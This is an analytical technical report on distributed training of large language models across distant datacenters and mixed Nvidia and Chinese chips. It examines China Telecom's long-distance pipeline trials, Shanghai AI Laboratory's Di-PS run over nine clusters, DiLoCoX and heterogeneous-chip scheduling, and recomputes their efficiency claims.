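The pipeline processed text in microbatches of two sequences, each 16,384 tokens long. Mixtral's layers output 4,096 numbers per token, so at two bytes per number, each microbatch requires sending 268 megabytes over the link in each direction. A global batch, meaning all the text in one iteration, contained 30 sequences at first, or 15 microbatches, which comes to 4 gigabytes each way. Spread over a minute, that averages roughly half a gigabit per second, about 1/200 of the telescope transfer's rate.

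The table lists the H20 runs for which Zhou and colleagues give iteration times, except one that repeated an earlier result. The efficiency figures in the last three rows are this report's calculations from those times, relative to the single-site run's 60.7 seconds per iteration.

| Run | Global batch | Overlap of computing and sending | Seconds per iteration | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
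| One site | 30 | off | 60.7 | baseline |
| Two sites | 30 | off | 68.4 | 88.75% |
| Two sites | 30 | on | 64.4 | 94.26% |
| One site | 128 | listed as off | 210.4 | baseline |
| Two sites | 128 | listed as off | 214.8 | 97.95% |
| Two sites, competing traffic | 30 | off | 171.1 | 35% |
| Two sites, competing traffic, reserved bandwidth | 30 | off | 70.2 | 86% |
| Two sites, 400 Mbit/s link | 30 | off | 185.3 | 33% |

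None of these times is close to the 16 seconds reported in the December announcement. The announcement may be based on a different test, perhaps with more chips or less text per iteration.

### From 88.75 to 94.26 percent

In the first comparison, splitting the job added 7.7 seconds to an iteration. Each of the 15 microbatches crossed the link once in each direction, so the added time averages about a quarter of a second per crossing. Light travels 2,000 km in a hundredth of a second. Most of the added time therefore came from pushing data through the link and the equipment at its ends while chips sat idle.

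Zhou and colleagues then let the chips compute while data was in transit. Before a chip starts on one microbatch, the software starts sending the previous result and receiving the next input. The pipeline also takes in more microbatches at the start of each iteration, so a stage is less likely to be idle.

Sending data can slow down training on a GPU, because communication software often uses some of the same processing units. The laboratory avoided this by copying the data from the GPU's memory to the server's main memory. A separate process on the server's CPU then sent it over the network. The extra copying took time, but it left the GPU free to compute.

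With this overlap, the added time fell from 7.7 to 3.7 seconds and relative efficiency rose to 94.26 percent. The baseline was still the one-site run without overlap. If overlap would also have sped up that run, the efficiency figure is too high, though probably only slightly, because local transfers are quick.

The white paper also describes a gateway that makes RDMA more tolerant of distance. The gateway near the sender confirms each packet immediately, so the sender doesn't wait for a reply from 2,000 km away. It keeps a copy of each packet until the far side confirms delivery, and resends only lost packets. At 100 Gbit/s, it would hold about 250 megabytes of unconfirmed data at any time. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much the gateway contributed to the training speeds.

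### Why a larger batch raised the figure to 98 percent

The last improvement came from raising the global batch from 30 sequences to 128, or from 15 microbatches to 64. Calculating how long the chips in a pipeline stand idle, even with no distance between them, shows why this helps.

Suppose that a pipeline has *p* stages, an iteration has *m* microbatches, and each stage needs a time *t* for its share of the work on one microbatch, forward and backward. The first stage needs *mt* to work through all of them. The last microbatch must then still pass through the other *p* − 1 stages, so the iteration takes (*m* + *p* − 1)*t* in total. Real schedules alternate between forward and backward work, but the total is the same. Each stage works for *mt* and stands idle for (*p* − 1)*t*, which gives:

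idle share = (*p* − 1) / (*m* + *p* − 1)

With six stages and 15 microbatches, the idle share is 5/20, or 25 percent. With 64 microbatches, it is 5/69, or 7.2 percent. The chips therefore work 92.8 percent of the time instead of 75 percent, and the formula predicts a 1.24-fold rise in throughput at one site. The laboratory measured a rise from 337 to 415 tokens per second per chip, or 1.23-fold. The close match suggests that the formula describes this pipeline well.

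A larger batch reduces the effect of distance for a similar reason. The chips work on other microbatches during most transfers, so they wait for the link mainly while the pipeline fills and empties, which happens once per iteration regardless of the number of microbatches. Distance added 4.4 seconds to the iteration with 64 microbatches, not much more than the 3.7 seconds it added to the overlapped run with 15. But the iteration with 64 was more than three times as long, so the loss fell to 2 percent.

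The white paper lists overlap as off for both runs with the larger batch, but this looks wrong. Without overlap, a run with 15 microbatches lost 7.7 seconds, so a run with 64 should have lost at least as much. The reported loss of 4.4 seconds makes more sense if overlap was on. The settings also look wrong for a run that used 32 H20s in two parallel pipelines, because the listed batch would give each pipeline seven and a half microbatches. The 98 percent result probably needed both overlap and the larger batch, although Zhou and colleagues credit only the batch.

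### Limits on the batch size

The laboratory compared both runs at the same batch size, so using the larger batch was fair in that respect. The larger batch also increased speed more than distance reduced it, and the split run with 128 sequences processed 21 percent more tokens per second than the one-site run with 30.

But the batch size also affects how a model learns, because the parameters change only once per iteration. A batch of 128 sequences contains 2.1 million tokens, which is ordinary for training a large model from scratch. A company that adapts a model to 50 million tokens of its own documents would get about 100 updates from each pass through them at the smaller batch size but only 24 at the larger one, which might be too few.

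Adding chips can also lower efficiency. The usual way to add them is data parallelism, in which copies of the pipeline split each iteration's microbatches. Four copies of the test pipeline would use 96 chips. With the same batch, each copy would get 16 microbatches, so the idle share would return to 24 percent. If distance still added about 4 seconds per iteration, relative efficiency would fall to about 94 percent.

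Engineers can enlarge the batch further or split it into smaller microbatches. Cutting each microbatch from 32,768 tokens to 4,096 would produce eight times as many. However, chips run less efficiently on very small microbatches, and beyond some size, a larger batch improves the model little more per update than a smaller one. The 98 percent figure therefore can't simply be applied to thousands of chips.

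Relative efficiency also depends on the speed of the chips. An H20 can perform at most about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with almost 1,000 trillion for an H100. The H20s in the test reached a respectable utilization of roughly 47 percent with the larger batch at one site, so poor software did not make the baseline artificially slow. But with chips as fast as the H100 and the same utilization, the iteration at one site would take about 31 seconds instead of 210. If distance still added 4.4 seconds, relative efficiency would be 88 percent.

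The 24 chips at two sites processed about 9,800 tokens per second. At that rate, they could process 2.5 billion tokens in three days, which is plenty for the company jobs that Zhou and colleagues have in mind. Training a model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would take six and a half years.

### Competing traffic and a slow link

Zhou and colleagues also tested the long link with competing traffic, using the smaller batch without overlap. The time per iteration rose from 68.4 to 171.1 seconds, reducing throughput by 60 percent. With reserved bandwidth, the same kind of interference raised the time per iteration only to 70.2 seconds, reducing throughput by less than 3 percent.

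This is stronger evidence for reserved bandwidth than the file transfer at the acceptance event, because it measures the effect on training. But the white paper does not give the amount of competing traffic. The comparison is with a network that left the job unprotected, so it doesn't show that CENI's method is better than a dedicated optical channel, which would also keep other traffic out.

In another run, the researchers limited the link between two clusters to 400 Mbit/s. An iteration then took 185.3 seconds, so throughput was 63 percent lower than in the undisturbed run. This is consistent with a rough calculation. The link takes 81 seconds to carry 4 gigabytes in one direction, and an iteration takes 61 seconds at one site. The total is therefore 142 seconds if the transfers in the two directions overlap completely, and 222 if they don't overlap at all. The measured time is about halfway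 between.

The busy link slowed training almost as much as the 400 Mbit/s link did, so heavy competing traffic can reduce a fast, unprotected link to roughly 0.5 Gbit/s of useful capacity. This agrees with the acceptance demonstration, in which the unreserved channel fell below 1 Gbit/s.

### Clusters with different owners

The slow link also tested the laboratory's scheduler, the software that decides where a job runs. At first the scheduler checked only for free chips, so its suggestions included the two clusters joined by the 400 Mbit/s link. Once it also accounted for the network, it no longer suggested that pair, and the job ran at its normal cross-datacenter speed on two better-connected clusters.

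Zhou and colleagues designed the scheduler for clusters with different owners and separate job queues. Two jobs that span the same clusters can easily block each other, with each holding chips in one cluster while waiting for chips the other job holds. To prevent this, the scheduler keeps one overall queue and has each cluster reorder its own queue to match. A job may displace less important work only when all of its parts are ready to start, and if one part loses its chips, the others must release theirs.

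In one test, a job had to wait because no cluster had three free servers with eight H20s each. The user then allowed it to run across servers with different owners, but another job took some of the chips before the first could start. When the user accepted the scheduler's option to reclaim them, the first job started.

The owners still have to let the scheduler rearrange their queues and interrupt their jobs, and a test on a few servers can't show whether rival owners would agree.

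### Adding four Iluvatar cards

The laboratory also tried mixed-chip training over the 2,000 km link. It added four BI150 cards from Iluvatar CoreX, a Chinese chip designer, to the 24 H20s. Each card contains two chips, so the run used 32 chips in all. An iteration with the smaller batch took 54.5 seconds, compared with 60.7 seconds for the H20s alone at one site.

Zhou and colleagues calculate that the mixed run was 95.47 percent as efficient as the one-site run. They divided total throughput by 28, counting each two-chip card once. Dividing by 32, the number of chips, would give 84 percent. Both calculations count an Iluvatar card or chip as equal to an H20, so neither measures how much of its own capacity each kind of chip delivered.

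The researchers also changed the pipeline. The H20 runs had six stages of four chips, while the mixed run had four stages of eight. By the formula above, this reduces the idle share from 25 to 16.7 percent, which alone would raise throughput by 11 percent. The mixed run's total throughput was also 11 percent higher than the one-site run's.

The Iluvatar cards may therefore have added little. By the formula, the 24 H20s alone would have processed about 9,500 tokens per second at one site in three stages of eight, compared with 9,000 for the mixed run. This comparison favors the H20s, because the estimate ignores the extra communication when eight chips instead of four share each layer, and only the mixed run had to send data over 2,000 km. To isolate the effect of mixing chips, the laboratory would have had to run the H20s alone in three stages across the same link, then add the Iluvatar cards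 as a fourth stage. The white paper reports no such test.

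## Shanghai AI Laboratory's run across nine clusters

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has trained a 100-billion-parameter model on as many as nine clusters at once. The run lasted 33 days, processed 2.3 trillion tokens and used 10,112 accelerators at its peak, about ten times as many as China Telecom used in its trials. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the networked systems conference NSDI, describes the run and its software. The research team came from the laboratory, China's National University of Defense Technology and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The paper reports that splitting the run across clusters added 6 percent overhead.

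The clusters exchanged data over ordinary internet protocols, with no lossless network between sites. This was possible because they used two-level training, in which each cluster worked separately for about two hours between exchanges. This method can produce a worse model, so the finished model's quality matters as much as the speed.

### The equations of two-level training

Let θ stand for the shared parameters, the full list of 100 billion numbers. At the start of a round, each of *n* clusters takes a copy of θ. Cluster *i* then trains its copy, θᵢ, on its own share of the data. In each inner step, it computes the gradient *g*ᵢ and moves its parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

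θᵢ ← θᵢ − *r* *g*ᵢ

The arrow means that the right side replaces the left. The inner learning rate *r* sets the length of the move. After *H* inner steps, the cluster compares its parameters with those it started from:

Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

Engineers call Δᵢ a pseudo-gradient, because the next formula uses it as if it were a gradient. This outer update averages the pseudo-gradients of all the clusters and moves the shared parameters, with an outer learning rate *R*:

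θ ← θ − *R* (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / *n*

If one parameter starts at 1.00 and two clusters move it to 0.90 and 0.80, their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. When *R* is 1, the new shared value is 0.85, halfway between the two copies. When *R* is 0.7, the setting in most of Li and colleagues' tests, the new value is 0.895. With *R* = 1 and one inner step per round, these formulas reduce to ordinary data parallelism.

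In practice, both levels use more elaborate rules. The inner steps use AdamW, a standard method that adapts the size of each parameter's move. The outer update uses momentum, which adds part of the previous outer updates to the current one, so the shared model moves faster in a direction that stays consistent from round to round.

Slow links are usable because the clusters go a long time between exchanges. At four bytes each, 100 billion parameters take up 400 gigabytes, which a 10 Gbit/s link carries in 320 seconds. If each step took a minute and the clusters exchanged this much after every step, they would spend 84 percent of their time waiting. One such transfer every two hours takes up less than 5 percent of the time.

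### Waiting or stale updates

In a synchronous run, the outer update needs a pseudo-gradient from every cluster, so each round takes as long as the slowest cluster. If one cluster needs two hours for a round and another needs three, the faster one is idle a third of the time. Engineers can give the slower cluster less work, but they can't plan for a cluster that breaks down halfway through a round.

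In asynchronous training, each cluster sends its changes as soon as it finishes, fetches the latest shared parameters and continues. No cluster waits for the others, but some updates are out of date when they arrive. Suppose a slow cluster starts with a parameter at 1.00 and moves it to 0.90, while faster clusters move the shared value to 0.70. The slow cluster's pseudo-gradient of 0.10 was calculated from the old value of 1.00. Applying it in full moves the shared value to 0.60, which may be too far.

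Li and colleagues tested this on a 1-billion-parameter model, using four emulated clusters and 64 inner steps per round. They made the clusters' speeds differ by up to 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent. Ordinary data parallelism and synchronous two-level training both converged: the model's error fell and settled at a low level. Simple asynchronous training failed to converge, and it did worse as the differences in speed grew.

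The researchers attribute the failure to stale and low-quality pseudo-gradients. Staleness alone seems an incomplete explanation when speeds differ by only 10 percent, and the size of the updates probably mattered too. A synchronous run averages four pseudo-gradients into one update, while Li and colleagues' asynchronous formula applies a full update for each. The shared model therefore moves about four times as far per round, and momentum amplifies the effect. A test with a smaller outer learning rate could have separated the two causes, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

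### A central server that filters updates

Li and colleagues' system, Di-PS, stores the shared parameters on a parameter server, a group of machines with which all the clusters exchange data. For the 100-billion-parameter model, this took 16 ordinary CPU servers, each holding some of the layers, and a leader program to coordinate them. The group needed at least 2,000 gigabytes of memory, including 400 to hold incoming parameters. An exchange works as follows:

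1. A cluster that has finished its inner steps asks the leader for permission to send.
2. The leader plans the transfer so that no two of the cluster's layers go to the same server at the same moment.
3. The cluster sends its parameters, and the servers compute the pseudo-gradient.
4. After a short wait for other clusters, the servers check the pseudo-gradients and update the shared parameters.
5. The clusters that took part fetch the result and start their next round.

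Earlier systems for two-level training added up the clusters' changes in a collective exchange, without a central server. Such an exchange runs at the speed of its slowest link. With a central server, a slow link delays mainly the cluster that uses it.

The wait in step 4 lets the servers average several updates instead of applying them one by one. Li and colleagues choose the wait *w* that minimizes *w* + *C*e^(−λ*w*), where *C* is the delay to a cluster that just misses an update and λ is the rate at which requests arrive. The solution is *w* = ln(*C*λ)/λ. In the 33-day run, updating and fetching took up to 245 seconds. With that as *C* and one request a minute, the best wait would be 84 seconds. Nine clusters spread evenly over two hours would send a request only every 800 seconds, and the best wait would then be zero. So the rule mainly groups updates from clusters that finish at nearly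 the same time.

The servers then apply what Li and colleagues call a pseudo-gradient penalty. The servers score each cluster by how many standard deviations the overall size of its pseudo-gradient lies above the recent average. If this score is more than three times the highest recent score, they leave the cluster out of the update. For example, if the average size is 10, the standard deviation is 2 and the highest recent score is 2.5, they exclude pseudo-gradients larger than 25. They average the remaining pseudo-gradients, giving more weight to clusters that processed more tokens, and shrink the result if its size exceeds 1.

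With these measures, the 1-billion-parameter test converged even when the speeds differed by up to 200 percent. It also converged when the researchers changed the exclusion threshold from three times the highest recent score to values between one and ten times. Excluding outliers may therefore have helped less than the limit on length or the short wait, which both restrict how far the shared model moves, but Li and colleagues did not test the measures separately.

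The paper also includes a proof that the error shrinks in proportion to τ/*T* + σ/√*T*, where *T* is the number of outer updates, τ is the delay and σ is the noise in the gradients. The delay term shrinks faster, so staleness should matter less as training goes on. But the proof assumes plain gradient steps and learning rates that get smaller as the delay and the number of inner steps grow. The real system uses AdamW and momentum, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

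The published pseudocode and the proof also treat a late cluster differently. In the proof, the cluster's change is measured from the parameters it started with, while in the pseudocode, the servers subtract the cluster's copy from the current shared parameters. In the earlier example, this subtraction gives 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20, and a full update would return the parameter to 0.90, erasing the faster clusters' progress. Li and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

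### Speed in controlled tests

Li and colleagues compared Di-PS with other methods on 16 small clusters of Nvidia GPUs. The strongest had two H800s, and the weakest had eight RTX 2080s, gaming cards from 2018. The fastest cluster trained about eight times as fast as the slowest. In two other set-ups, they used 16 identical clusters of H800s and artificially slowed some of them. In each test, one cluster had a link of 10, 5 or 1 Gbit/s, and the others had 10 Gbit/s links.

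Di-PS processed 1.27 to 4.67 times as many tokens per second as synchronous two-level training. Much of the gain came from clusters not having to wait for one another. As the researchers added progressively slower clusters, the synchronous method's total speed peaked at 12 clusters and fell with each later addition. Di-PS's total speed kept rising, and with two or more clusters it was over 98 percent of what the clusters would have reached with no exchanges.

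Di-PS was between 1.00 and 1.60 times as fast as asynchronous training without a central server. The gains were larger when one link was much slower than the others. When the links were equal, the main benefit was that the model converged.

### The 6 percent figure

The clusters in the 33-day run differed in size, chip speed and reliability. In the table, the rate per chip is each cluster's peak 16-bit rate divided by its number of chips. An exchange includes sending, updating and fetching.

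| Cluster | Chips | Peak rate per chip (trillion operations per second) | Average seconds per exchange | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (five clusters) | 1,024 each | 370 | 440 | 3 in total |
| B | 896 | 370 | 437 | 1 |
| C | 1,472 | 224 | 237 | 4 |
| D | 448 | 512 | 276 | 2 |
| E | 2,176 | 220 | 347 | 31 |

The clusters exchanged parameters about every two hours. Each exchange took the A clusters 440 seconds, or 6.1 percent of that time, while the share for cluster C was only 3.3 percent. The 6 percent overhead that Li and colleagues report is therefore the share of time spent on exchanges. They describe it as overhead compared with single-cluster training, but they did not run the same job in a single cluster. The figure is still a plausible measure of lost speed, because the clusters trained independently between exchanges. It does not include any learning lost because the copies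 of the model drifted apart.

The links between sites were probably faster than the 10 to 25 Gbit/s marked on Li and colleagues' diagram. In production, the clusters sent parameters as two-byte numbers, which came to 200 gigabytes in each direction. Cluster C sent its parameters in 60 seconds, an average of 27 Gbit/s, so the label must describe each server's connection rather than the whole site's. Even so, cluster C's internal network ports add up to 147 Tbit/s, over 5,000 times that average, compared with a ratio of 32 in China Telecom's 500 km trial.

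An earlier estimate had suggested that a run of this size would need more bandwidth. He, Zhuang and Wu (2024), in *Exploring Scaling Laws for Local SGD in Large Language Model Training*, derived a formula for efficiency when clusters stop computing during exchanges:

efficiency = 1 / (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*nC* / (3*BsW*))

Here *m* is the number of clusters, *n* the number of chips in each cluster, and *s* the number of steps between exchanges. *C* is the number of operations per second that each chip sustains, *B* the number of tokens per step across all clusters, and *W* the bandwidth between clusters in bytes per second. Model size cancels out because a larger model takes longer both to compute and to send. For eight clusters of 1,024 GPUs, with 64 or 128 steps of 4 million tokens between exchanges, He and colleagues concluded that a bandwidth of 40 Gbit/s was practically mandatory.

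Li and colleagues' clusters did far more work between exchanges. They processed 2.3 trillion tokens over about 400 rounds, or 5.8 billion per round, compared with 0.5 billion in He and colleagues' 128-step example. Li and colleagues' chips were also slower. The formula gives 47 percent for He and colleagues' example with 10 Gbit/s and chips that sustain 150 trillion operations per second. It gives 96 percent with approximate figures from the 33-day run.

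### Slow clusters behind a small overhead

The run seems to have seldom had all its chips, judging by Li and colleagues' failure statistics. Multiplying each cluster's number of failures by the average time between them gives roughly the number of days it took part. By this estimate, clusters A and B took part for the full 33 days, C and E for 28 or 29, and D for only 6. All nine clusters can therefore have worked together for at most about six days, and the run averaged about 9,200 chips.

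The run's total of about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then be 16 percent of what these chips could have done at their peak rates. Li and colleagues put Meta's utilization at 38 to 41 percent when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Exchanges took up at most 6 percent of the time, so most of the shortfall must have arisen inside the clusters, from slow software, slow internal networks or chips that fall well short of their nominal speed.

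As in the earlier trials, the overhead looks small because the chips computed slowly. They averaged about 50 trillion operations per second. At 400 trillion, a two-hour round would have taken about 15 minutes, and a 440-second exchange would have taken up a third of the total time. Keeping the overhead small at that speed would require much faster links, or longer rounds that might reduce the model's quality.

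### Failures in a new cluster

Of the 41 failures, 31 hit cluster E. Li and colleagues explain that it was newly built and that its operators had had little time to find faulty parts. The most common problem was a breakdown in communication between chips within a cluster, which caused 17 failures. Chips running out of memory caused five, and the software that manages the clusters caused another five. The failures caused by this software took the longest to repair, at 2 hours and 40 minutes on average.

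Repairs took about 49 hours altogether. In a tightly coupled job, every failure stops all the chips, so the run would have lost 6 percent of its 33 days, plus any work done since the last checkpoint. In Di-PS, the other clusters kept training during repairs. Cluster E held about a fifth of the chips, so if repairs took equally long everywhere, the run lost little more than 1 percent of its computing time. This saving roughly equals the computing time lost to the exchanges. However, the operator of a tightly coupled job would probably have left out a cluster as unreliable as E.

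The parameter server failed four times. Three failures affected single servers, which recovered in about three minutes, and the fourth stopped the leader for 44 minutes. When the leader fails, the clusters continue their inner steps and skip the exchange. Clusters can also join or leave during a run, and this run had six planned changes as chips became available or their owners needed them elsewhere.

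### The quality of the finished model

Li and colleagues compared their model with three others from 2024 on seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, reading, mathematics and programming. It beat Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on all seven and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B on five. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B beat the laboratory's model on five, two of them by less than a point. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the laboratory's model scored 81.4 percent, against 79.3 for Llama 3.1 70B and 85.0 for Qwen2.5-72B.

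So the run produced a capable model by the standards of 2024. But the models learned from different data, so these scores can't show whether the same data would have produced a better model in a single cluster. The 33 days also may not have been the model's entire training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, over six times as many, and the pseudocode for Di-PS starts from an "initial pretrained model". If the laboratory had already trained the model in one place, the cross-datacenter run accounts for only part of the model's ability.

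The best controlled evidence comes from a 14-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained by three methods, with 16 emulated clusters. On MMLU, ordinary data parallelism scored 77.1 percent, Di-PS 76.1 and synchronous two-level training 73.4. Di-PS also scored two points lower than data parallelism on a reading test, but three points higher on a reasoning test. MMLU scores this high usually require training on trillions of tokens, so the test probably started from the published weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. If so, it shows that Di-PS can continue training a good model without damaging it, which is easier than training one from scratch. They also tested 1-billion-parameter models, but these all scored close to 25 percent on MMLU, the same as guessing, so the results don't show which method is better.

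Other research suggests that the loss of quality can be small but depends on the run's setup. In tests by He and colleagues on models of up to 3 billion parameters, two-level training with 32 inner steps between exchanges came close to ordinary training, but the models got steadily worse as that number rose. In Li and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter tests, 64 and 128 inner steps worked about equally well, and much longer rounds gave worse results. Li and colleagues don't report the number of inner steps for the 33-day run. If each cluster used 4 million tokens per step, it would be around 160.

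The number of clusters may matter too. In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) trained a model across three countries and kept the chips computing 90 to 95 percent of the time. But in their shorter tests, eight copies of the model learned less from the same amount of computing than a model trained with ordinary data parallelism. The Shanghai run had up to nine copies, although it lasted far longer than those tests.

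### China Mobile's test over slower links

A subsidiary of China Mobile, another large state-owned carrier, tried two-level training with much less bandwidth. Its engineers worked with the company Zero Gravity Labs to train a 107-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 on 160 Nvidia A800s. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method was 357 times as fast as ordinary data parallelism over 1 Gbit/s links. The engineers used software to slow the connections between the machines rather than linking distant datacenters.

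At 1 Gbit/s, two-level training alone is not enough. Qi and colleagues calculate that three clusters would need 1.18 hours to exchange the changes to a 100-billion-parameter model, after only about eight minutes of computing. They therefore combined three ways of reducing the delay:

- Each group of chips trained for 125 steps before an exchange, at least at the start of the run.
- The software compressed the changes about eightfold, by approximating large tables of numbers with smaller ones and by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16.
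- The chips started the next round while the changes from the last one were still traveling, so each outer update arrived one round late.

The first two together reduced the traffic about a thousandfold. Model quality clearly fell in Qi and colleagues' measurements, though they describe the effect as negligible. After 4,000 steps, the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, was 3.90 with ordinary training and 4.20 with DiLoCoX. These losses correspond to choosing among about 49 and 67 equally likely tokens, respectively. Without compression the loss was 4.02, so compression accounts for more than half of the difference.

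The test was also very short. It used WikiText-103, about 100 million words from Wikipedia, which is tiny for a model of this size. The gap might have narrowed or widened over a full training run.

The factor of 357 is so large because the comparison run processed only 10.4 tokens per second while its chips waited for the network. DiLoCoX processed 3,728 tokens per second. At 40 percent utilization, 160 A800s in one well-connected cluster would process about 31,000, so DiLoCoX's relative efficiency was only about 12 percent. At its speed, training on 2.3 trillion tokens would take nearly 20 years. The test is evidence that a very large model can learn something over a very slow link, but with a considerable loss of speed and quality. Li and colleagues avoided much of this loss by using faster links and sending the parameters without such heavy compression.

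### The unnamed chips and sites

Li and colleagues do not name the makers of the chips in the 33-day run. They call the chips NPUs, a term that Chinese engineers often use for domestic accelerators such as Huawei's. But their paper also uses it for the H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3, so the term doesn't show that the run used Chinese chips.

The peak rates are better evidence of which chips the laboratory used. Nvidia's A100 and A800 reach 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the H20 about 148 trillion and the H800 almost 1,000 trillion. None of these matches the 370, 224, 220 or 512 trillion in the laboratory's clusters. Unless Li and colleagues adjusted the figures or some clusters contained several kinds of chip, most of the hardware was probably not from Nvidia. The different rates also suggest at least three kinds of chip, which would make this a mixed-chip run. Two-level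 training makes mixing chips easier, because chips in different clusters only have to exchange parameters every two hours.

The researchers also don't say where the clusters are or how far apart. This omission matters less than it would for the fiber trials, because even over 2,000 km the delay is negligible compared with a transfer of one to three minutes, as long as the links lose few packets. But without the locations, it is unclear whether the nine clusters were at nine separate sites. The five identical A clusters, for example, could be in neighboring buildings.

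Li and colleagues' reasons for splitting the run would apply outside China too. They cite power, cooling and the cost of networks, estimating that ten clusters of 1,000 chips need 240 switches, while one cluster of 10,000 needs about 400. They also say that over 98 percent of jobs need fewer than 100 chips. They add that large groups of A100s or H100s are hard to obtain, but do not discuss the export rules.

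### From Shanghai to Jinan

The laboratory had named locations in an earlier announcement, on July 21, 2025, of a system for training large models across distant computing centers. The system was part of DeepLink, the laboratory's software for combining different kinds of chip. According to PANews' *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory releases ultra-large-scale cross-domain mixed training technology solution* (2025), which cited Xinhua Finance, the system had connected centers in Shanghai and Jinan "over 1,500 kilometers" and had also linked centers in Beijing, Shanghai, Guizhou and elsewhere.

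PANews does not explain the 1,500 km figure. Shanghai and Jinan are about 725 km apart in a straight line, and a fiber route twice that long would be unusual. The figure could instead be the length of a round trip, which is about 1,450 km by the straight-line distance, or include a loop of fiber like those in China Telecom's trials.

The announcement describes long-term, stable training of models with "hundreds of billions of parameters", but doesn't give the number of chips, the length of the run or its efficiency. The English phrase may be a loose translation of a Chinese term that often means about 100 billion, the size of the model in the Di-PS run. The laboratory may have been describing the same software or even the same run, but Li and colleagues don't mention DeepLink or the two cities.

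Later DeepLink announcements have been about sharing computing power more broadly. In March 2026, the laboratory launched a platform that schedules work across supercomputers and AI computing centers, according to Xinhua. The Xinhua report doesn't mention any model trained across sites. In July, Science and Technology Daily reported the release of another DeepLink platform, meant to let chips with different specifications compensate for each other's weaknesses.

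## Mixing Nvidia and Chinese chips in one run

The nine Di-PS clusters probably contained several kinds of chip, but they exchanged parameters only every two hours. In ordinary training, chips have to work together within every step. Engineers who mix chips from different makers therefore have to give them a way to send each other data, divide the work to suit their speeds, and make sure they support the same mathematical operations and produce nearly the same results.

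Engineers now have a fix for each problem and have run mixed jobs on more than 1,000 real chips. But the best-documented large tests used no Nvidia chips, and no developer appears to have documented training a released frontier model this way.

### Moving data between makes

Each chipmaker supplies its own communication library, the software that moves data between chips and adds up their gradients. Nvidia's is NCCL, AMD's is RCCL and Huawei's is HCCL, and they can't exchange data with one another. The simplest workaround is to copy the data from the chip to its server's main memory, send it to the other server, and copy it onto the receiving chip. The open-source library Gloo does this for almost any chip, but the copying is slow.

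A faster method relies on the network cards, because servers of different makes usually support the same RDMA commands. The cards move data directly between the two chips' memories, while the server's processor only issues instructions. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang et al., 2026) used this method to connect Nvidia A800s with another vendor's chips and reached more than six times Gloo's bandwidth.

Adding up gradients is harder, because the chips have to do the arithmetic and code written for one make won't run on another. Wang and colleagues leave the addition to each maker's own library. Their software places the incoming data on different chips from the local data, so the local library adds the two as if both had come from its own cluster. This takes extra transfers, and the operation reached at most 71 percent of the bandwidth that the slower make achieved on its own, compared with up to 98 percent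 for an operation that only gathers data.

Most mixed systems therefore use pipeline parallelism between chips of different makes. Each pipeline stage only has to pass its output to the next stage, not sum results with it. They use tensor and data parallelism only within groups of identical chips.

### Splitting the layers unevenly

A pipeline runs at the pace of its slowest stage, so a faster chip should get more layers. Suppose a model has 40 layers in two stages, with one chip per stage. For each microbatch, the forward and backward passes together take 1 millisecond per layer on the fast chip and 2 on the slow chip. If each chip gets 20 layers, the fast one finishes in 20 milliseconds and then sits idle for another 20. Splitting the layers in proportion to speed would give the fast chip two thirds of them, or 26.7. Rounding to 27 and 13 gives stage times of 27 and 26 milliseconds.

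Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*, estimate the time for a whole training step by calculating the following for each stage *i* and taking the largest result:

*b* *t*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *α* × (sum of *t*ⱼ over all other stages)

Here *b* is the number of microbatches, *t*ᵢ is how long stage *i* takes to process one microbatch, and *u*ᵢ is how long it takes to update its parameters. The last term is the wait while the pipeline fills and empties, and *α* is 1 for the most common schedule. The table applies the formula to the example, assuming 32 microbatches and no update time.

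| Chips | Layers | Stage times (ms) | Step time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two slow | 20 and 20 | 40 and 40 | 1,320 |
| Fast and slow, equal split | 20 and 20 | 20 and 40 | 1,300 |
| Fast and slow, proportional split | 27 and 13 | 27 and 26 | 890 |
| Fast and slow, fast chip short of memory | 16 and 24 | 16 and 48 | 1,552 |
| Two fast | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 | 660 |

Replacing one of two slow chips with a chip twice as fast shortens each training step by less than 2 percent if the work is still split equally. Splitting it in proportion to each chip's speed shortens the step by almost a third, to within about 1 percent of the 880 milliseconds that the chips' combined speed would allow. Tang and colleagues saw a similar effect on 1,408 real chips of two types, where an even split made each step 26 percent longer than the uneven one.

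### When memory forbids the best split

More layers also need more memory, which the fast chip may not have. In the fourth row of the table, the fast chip can hold only 16 layers, so the slow chip has to take the other 24, and the pair is slower than two slow chips would be.

*MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) reports a test on real hardware that split Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, between two vendors' chips, one with 32 gigabytes of memory and the other with 64. These memory sizes and the chips' speeds match the paper's figures for Biren's BR104P and Huawei's Ascend 910B. Dividing the layers by the paper's measure of speed gave the 32-gigabyte chip 21 layers, and it ran out of memory. Giving it 8 layers and the other chip 24 worked, at 55 trillion operations per second. The two chips had reached 70 and 86 trillion on their own shares of the layers, so the pair delivered only 35 percent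 of its combined speed.

The speeds in this test are hard to reconcile. Meng and colleagues put the chip with less memory at 1.9 times the effective speed of the other, yet it was slower when each ran alone. That ratio doesn't affect the memory failure, but it might affect the ideal split.

One remedy is recomputation. A chip normally keeps intermediate results from the forward pass for the backward pass. Discarding them and recalculating them later saves memory but takes more time. Meng and colleagues' planner lets only the chips that are short of memory do this. They based it on measurements from 20 GPUs of three makes, including four Nvidia A100s, and their results for 40 and 60 GPUs are simulations. In a test on a smaller real cluster, the planner's configuration balanced memory best, but its steps took 9 percent longer than those of the fastest configuration, which a rival planner recommended.

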